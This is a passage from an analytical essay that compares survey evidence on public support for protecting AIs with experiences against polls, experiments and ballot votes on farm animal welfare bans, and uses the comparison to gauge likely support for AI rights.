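Support for protecting AI was twice as high among the public, and nearly four times as high among AI researchers, when the question specified that the AI had subjective experience. Because the same people answered both versions, this is better evidence that people care about what an AI can feel than the AIMS comparison of sentient AIs with all AIs. But seeing the versions side by side may have exaggerated the difference by prompting people to distinguish between them.

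An AI with experiences received only about half the support that animals did. Among the public, 73% strongly agreed with protecting animals, compared with 16% for such an AI. Some respondents may have struggled to accept the assumption that an AI could feel anything, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many people probably give artificial beings less weight, even when asked to suppose that they have experiences.

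Using Prolific could also have lowered the scores for AI, since Sentience Institute found less concern for AI on that platform than in its Ipsos sample. But the gap between the public's scores for animals and for AIs with experiences is about 1.4 standard deviations, in line with the rough AIMS estimates of 1.2 to 1.5 from Ipsos samples. The choice of panel may affect how much concern people express for AI, but it doesn't explain the large gap between animals and AI.

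Wording makes a larger difference to views on banning such AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. Excluding people who did neither, as AIMS does, puts support at about 43%. Support was 57% among Prolific users who answered the AIMS question on sentient AI later in 2024. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer, whereas AIMS offers only "no opinion", so some people who are merely uneasy may say they support a ban in AIMS.

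### Questions about whom AI should serve

In the surveys above, researchers asked whom people or the law should protect, not whose interests AI should serve. Dreksler and colleagues came closest to the second question when they asked about the duties of an AI with subjective experience. About 85% of the public and 81% of the AI researchers agreed that such an AI should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well, and the wording explicitly included non-humans. 6% of the public and 8% of the AI researchers disagreed.

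This high level of agreement counts against the idea that people want AI to disregard animals altogether. But treating a being well requires much less than working on its behalf. A plumber can be kind to a customer's dog while working only for the customer. The question also applied only to AIs with experiences of their own. Respondents may have thought that such duties come with having a mind, and they might not expect the same of an AI they regard as a tool.

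The 91% support for protecting animals' welfare also does not show whom people want AI to serve. To find out, pollsters would have to ask about a conflict, such as whether an AI that manages a chicken farm should give weight to the hens' suffering when doing so would make eggs more expensive.

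## Surveys, experiments and votes on farm animals

Most Americans eat meat, so when they answer questions about farm animals, they have to weigh the animals' interests against something they enjoy. Voters have also decided several ballot measures on farm animals, which lets researchers compare what people tell pollsters with how they vote.

### Support for bans in the AFT survey

Sentience Institute ran its AFT survey six times between 2017 and 2025. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) contains the answers of all 7,165 respondents, whom Ipsos recruited to match the US census. AFT uses the same answer scale as AIMS, and the institute's reports again leave out people with no opinion.

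*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported that nearly half of those with an opinion in the first wave supported a ban on slaughterhouses. The table adds the 2021 results from *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022).

| Support for a ban on | 2017, with an opinion | 2021, with an opinion | 2017, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | 48.9% | 52.7% | 42% |
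| Slaughterhouses | 47.4% | 49.1% | 43% |
| Animal farming | 32.5% | 38.8% | 30% |

Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) reports that in 2025 about two in five respondents supported banning slaughterhouses and factory farming, and close to a third supported banning animal farming. These shares are similar to the 2017 figures for all respondents. Ladak and Anthis also found no significant trend between 2017 and 2021 in their overall index of opposition to animal farming.

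The results surprised the institute's researchers, who before the first wave had expected support of 15 to 42% for a slaughterhouse ban and 4 to 30% for a ban on animal farming. Of the same respondents, 97.5% also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. Most supporters of a slaughterhouse ban must therefore have endorsed a choice that the ban would take away. The conflict is slightly weaker than it looks, because the statement's second claim is about being lectured, which people can resent while still wanting laws on how farms operate.

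A slaughterhouse ban got 15 points more support than a ban on animal farming, which is also odd, since farmers could hardly sell meat without slaughterhouses. A better explanation than acquiescence is that many people hear "slaughterhouse" and "factory farm" as names for places where workers mistreat animals, and want to ban the mistreatment. People who agree with everything would support both bans, so acquiescence doesn't explain the gap.

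Another answer from 2017 fits this explanation. Of the respondents, 75.4% said the animal products they buy usually come from humanely treated animals, although Our World in Data cites an estimate that 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms. Someone who believes their own meat comes from a good farm can support a ban on factory farming and expect to keep eating the same way.

Anthis included few reverse-worded statements in the 2017 questionnaire, to avoid confusing respondents, and conceded that this might have been a mistake. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) reports that the statement "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses" has since been added.

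In the AIMS supplement, responses to a similar pair of statements about AI regulation suggested that acquiescence inflated agreement by about 4 points. The same correction would lower support for a slaughterhouse ban in 2021 from 49% to 45%, which is still high for a country where most people eat meat. However, a reversed statement doesn't reveal misunderstanding. Someone who takes "slaughterhouses" to mean places of needless cruelty would support the ban and reject the opposite statement, so their answers would look consistent.

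### What happens when people learn what a ban means

Norwood and Murray (2018), in *Food Demand Survey*, a monthly online survey by Oklahoma State University, repeated the institute's question because they found the result hard to believe. Again, 47% agreed. They then asked those supporters whether they had been aware that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that people could not eat meat without them. 27.1% said they had not. Counting these people as opponents leaves

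0.47 × (1 − 0.271) ≈ 0.34,

or 34% in support. Norwood and Murray thought even this was too high, Illinois Extension (2018) reports, because earlier questions about such things as discomfort with the food industry might have made people less favourable to meat than they usually are.

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* adds that people had good reason to claim they had understood the question, such as avoiding embarrassment. If some did so falsely, the true figure would be even lower. But Norwood and Murray also assumed that everyone who had misunderstood would switch to opposing the ban, and some might not have. The 34% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

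Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, looked at whether earlier questions influence later answers by prompting people to think of themselves in a particular way. They found less of this than of a simpler tendency to give answers similar to the previous ones. They also showed about half of their respondents the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and the others the same statement with "and will stop eating meat" added.

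In a tally of about 1,500 of their responses, which Norwood could not confirm, 26.5% agreed with the short version and 18.2% with the long one. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 42% and 24%. Agreeing with the long version meant making a personal promise as well as supporting a law, so some of those who rejected it may still have wanted the ban.

### The Rethink Priorities experiments

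In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and charities, framed the question to resemble a real political debate. It told respondents that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, and defined these as places where farmed animals are killed for meat. Respondents then read an argument for the ban (killing animals is wrong and no way of doing it is humane) and one against it (people have a right to eat meat, and current practices are humane and keep meat affordable). They could answer "support", "oppose" or "don't know".

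Half of the 700 respondents in the first survey had to explain their answer, as did everyone in the second, larger survey. The percentages below are weighted and include people who answered "don't know".

| Survey | Respondents | Support | 95% interval | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, without an explanation | 350 | 20.4% | 11.0–34.7% | 62.7% |
| First, with an explanation | 350 | 7.9% | 4.3–14.0% | 75.3% |
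| Second, with an explanation | 2,698 | 15.7% | 13.0–18.8% | 67.7% |

The comparable AFT figures, for all respondents, are about 39 to 43%. Even the top of the widest interval, 34.7%, is below that range.

The effect of having to explain an answer is much less certain. The weighting was so heavy that the interval for the 20.4% figure is about as wide as one from a simple random sample of 45 people. Without weights, support was 16.5% in one group and 11.5% in the other, a difference that falls just short of conventional statistical significance with groups of 350. The second survey also found twice as much support as the first under the same conditions. Rethink Priorities suggests that the second survey's many other questions about animals, which concerned rat poison, may have made people more sympathetic. I would trust the 15.7% figure more than the 7.9% figure.

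The experiment differed from the AFT survey in its sample, definition, arguments and answer options. It had no group that answered the original AFT statement, so it can't separate the effects of these differences. Its respondents came from Prolific, where support for banning sentient AI was 9 points lower than in the Ipsos sample. A similar difference here would account for about a third of the fall from 43% to 16%.

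Defenders of the AFT survey reply that no wording is neutral and that the results depend on which arguments people read. Rethink Priorities agrees that the arguments matter. Its argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, which few meat eaters believe, and its argument against the ban was that current practices are humane.

The AFT survey also has a question with arguments on both sides, but its wording is more favorable to a ban on all animal farming. The argument for the ban is that a transition to plant-based and cultured foods would reduce harm to humans and animals, and the argument against it is the wish to keep the meat that consumers are used to. In 2021 the average answer was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, somewhat in favor of the ban. That doesn't mean a majority would vote for it, because people can lean towards an idea without wanting it to become law.

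Rethink Priorities also answers the objection that other researchers had already replicated the AFT result. It argues that repeating a question shows that people will answer it the same way again, but not that they understand it as the researchers do. This seems right to me, and it applies to AIMS too. The Rethink Priorities figures are a more credible forecast than the AFT ones of what would happen if Congress debated a ban, since voters would certainly hear from the meat industry. The AFT answers are still informative about people's unease with how farms treat animals.

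### Milder measures

*Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, a 2025 survey by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, found that between 71% and 85% of US adults considered each of the standard practices it described unacceptable. Battery cages for hens drew the most objections (85%), followed by crates for pregnant pigs and the killing of male chicks in a macerator (both 84%). The gassing of pigs drew the fewest (71%). Republicans objected a little less than Democrats, but their average rating was still "somewhat unacceptable".

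According to Sentient Media, these respondents also came from Prolific. Since they overwhelmingly reject cages, the low support for a slaughterhouse ban in the Rethink Priorities surveys is unlikely to mean that Prolific users are indifferent to animals. Together, the results suggest that most users want farms to treat animals better but still want to eat animals.

People may disapprove of something without giving it priority. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that 45% of US respondents supported a ban on factory farming and 30% opposed it, but only 1% of respondents named factory farming among the three most important issues facing their country. In the 2017 AFT survey, 68.8% of those with an opinion agreed that factory farming is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". The 1% and 69% figures differ mostly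 because respondents had to choose among issues in the first survey and only had to agree or disagree with a statement in the second.

A second Faunalytics study, *Political Animals?*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical candidates whose policies and other traits vary at random. This lets researchers isolate the effect of each policy. Candidates who wanted stronger farm animal regulations to reduce the number of animals on factory farms won 61% of the expected vote in a two-person race. They won 70% among liberals, 58% among moderates and 55% among conservatives.

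The 61% is the vote share of candidates who backed the policy, not the share of people who support it. A policy that made no difference would leave a candidate with about 50%, so this one added about 11 points. It was the only one of eight proposals that did better than promising no change to food policy. Another proposal, ending new factory farms, made candidates seem more empathetic but didn't win them significantly more votes than saying nothing. When the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals asked about the same idea directly in 2023, 75% were in favour, Sentient Media reports.

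### Votes and purchases

Real votes show a similar difference between reforms and bans. The table compares four of these votes with the closest poll results, all of which are for the United States as a whole.

| Vote | Measure | Voted yes | Nearest poll result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 (Proposition 12) | Minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves | 63% | 84–85% find battery cages and pig crates unacceptable |
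| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming over 25 years | 37% | 49–53% support a ban on factory farming |
| Sioux Falls, 2022 | No new slaughterhouses in the city | 48% | 47–49% support a ban on slaughterhouses |
| Denver, 2024 | Close slaughterhouses in the city | About 36% | 47–49% support a ban on slaughterhouses |

None of these votes closely matches its poll question. Proposition 12 comes nearest because it specifically restricted cages and crates. Nearly two-thirds of California voters approved it, even though it also covered meat and eggs from other states and so could raise their own food bills. Pork producers have fought the law in court, and Farm Sanctuary's *Most Americans Oppose These Cruel ‘Standard’ Factory Farming Practices* describes a bill in Congress that would void it.

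The Swiss initiative would have applied strict standards to imports as well as to Swiss farms. Its defeat shows that a ban on factory farming can lose heavily even with a long transition. The result can't show that the American polls are wrong, because the voters were Swiss and Switzerland already had tighter rules than most countries.

The 48% in Sioux Falls matches the AFT figure, but probably by coincidence. Rethink Priorities notes that the campaign's organisers objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby but were happy for others to operate outside the city.

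Denver's measure was more about animals, and "slaughterhouse" had a specific meaning there because the city had one large plant, an employee-owned lamb processor. Voters heard about the jobs at stake. Supporters also had some advantages, because Denver is a liberal city and residents could have kept buying lamb from elsewhere. Support was still more than 10 points below the AFT figure. It was about 20 points above the 16% in the larger Rethink Priorities survey, but that question was about a national ban, which would affect meat eaters far more.

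People's purchases suggest much less concern for farm animals than their votes do. More than 90% of US consumers eat meat, Food Dive reports, and Our World in Data finds that Americans now slaughter more animals than ever. Rethink Priorities cites research on cage-free eggs that found a "vote-buy gap", in which many people vote to ban a product they buy.

People can consistently vote for a cage-free law and still buy cheaper eggs. One shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs changes almost nothing, while a law changes every farm and makes everyone share the cost. Many shoppers also believe that their meat already comes from well-treated animals. Purchases therefore understate moral concern, while agreement with a survey statement overstates it. A binding vote seems the fairest measure of the three, although the result also depends on jobs, prices and the quality of each campaign.

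### What this suggests about support for AI rights

No electorate has voted on rights for AI, so applying the farm animal results to AI is an inference. The AIMS statements resemble the AFT ones in wording, scale and sample, and they also omit what people would have to give up. About as many people supported a global ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent as supported a slaughterhouse ban. If a proposal meant giving up a useful service, support would probably fall a lot. Support for rules against cruelty should fall less, as it did for rules protecting hens in California.

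The same caution applies to the 30% who called AI welfare one of the world's most important social issues. Despite 69% agreement about factory farming, only 1% named it a national priority, so presumably very few people would name AI welfare.

The analogy is weakest on what people would have to give up. People have eaten meat all their lives, but most don't yet depend on an AI they believe can suffer, because only a minority think such AIs already exist. Protections for sentient AI might therefore be easier to pass before people rely on it. But most people know far less about AI than about meat, so a campaign by either side could change their opinions more than the arguments in the slaughterhouse experiments did.
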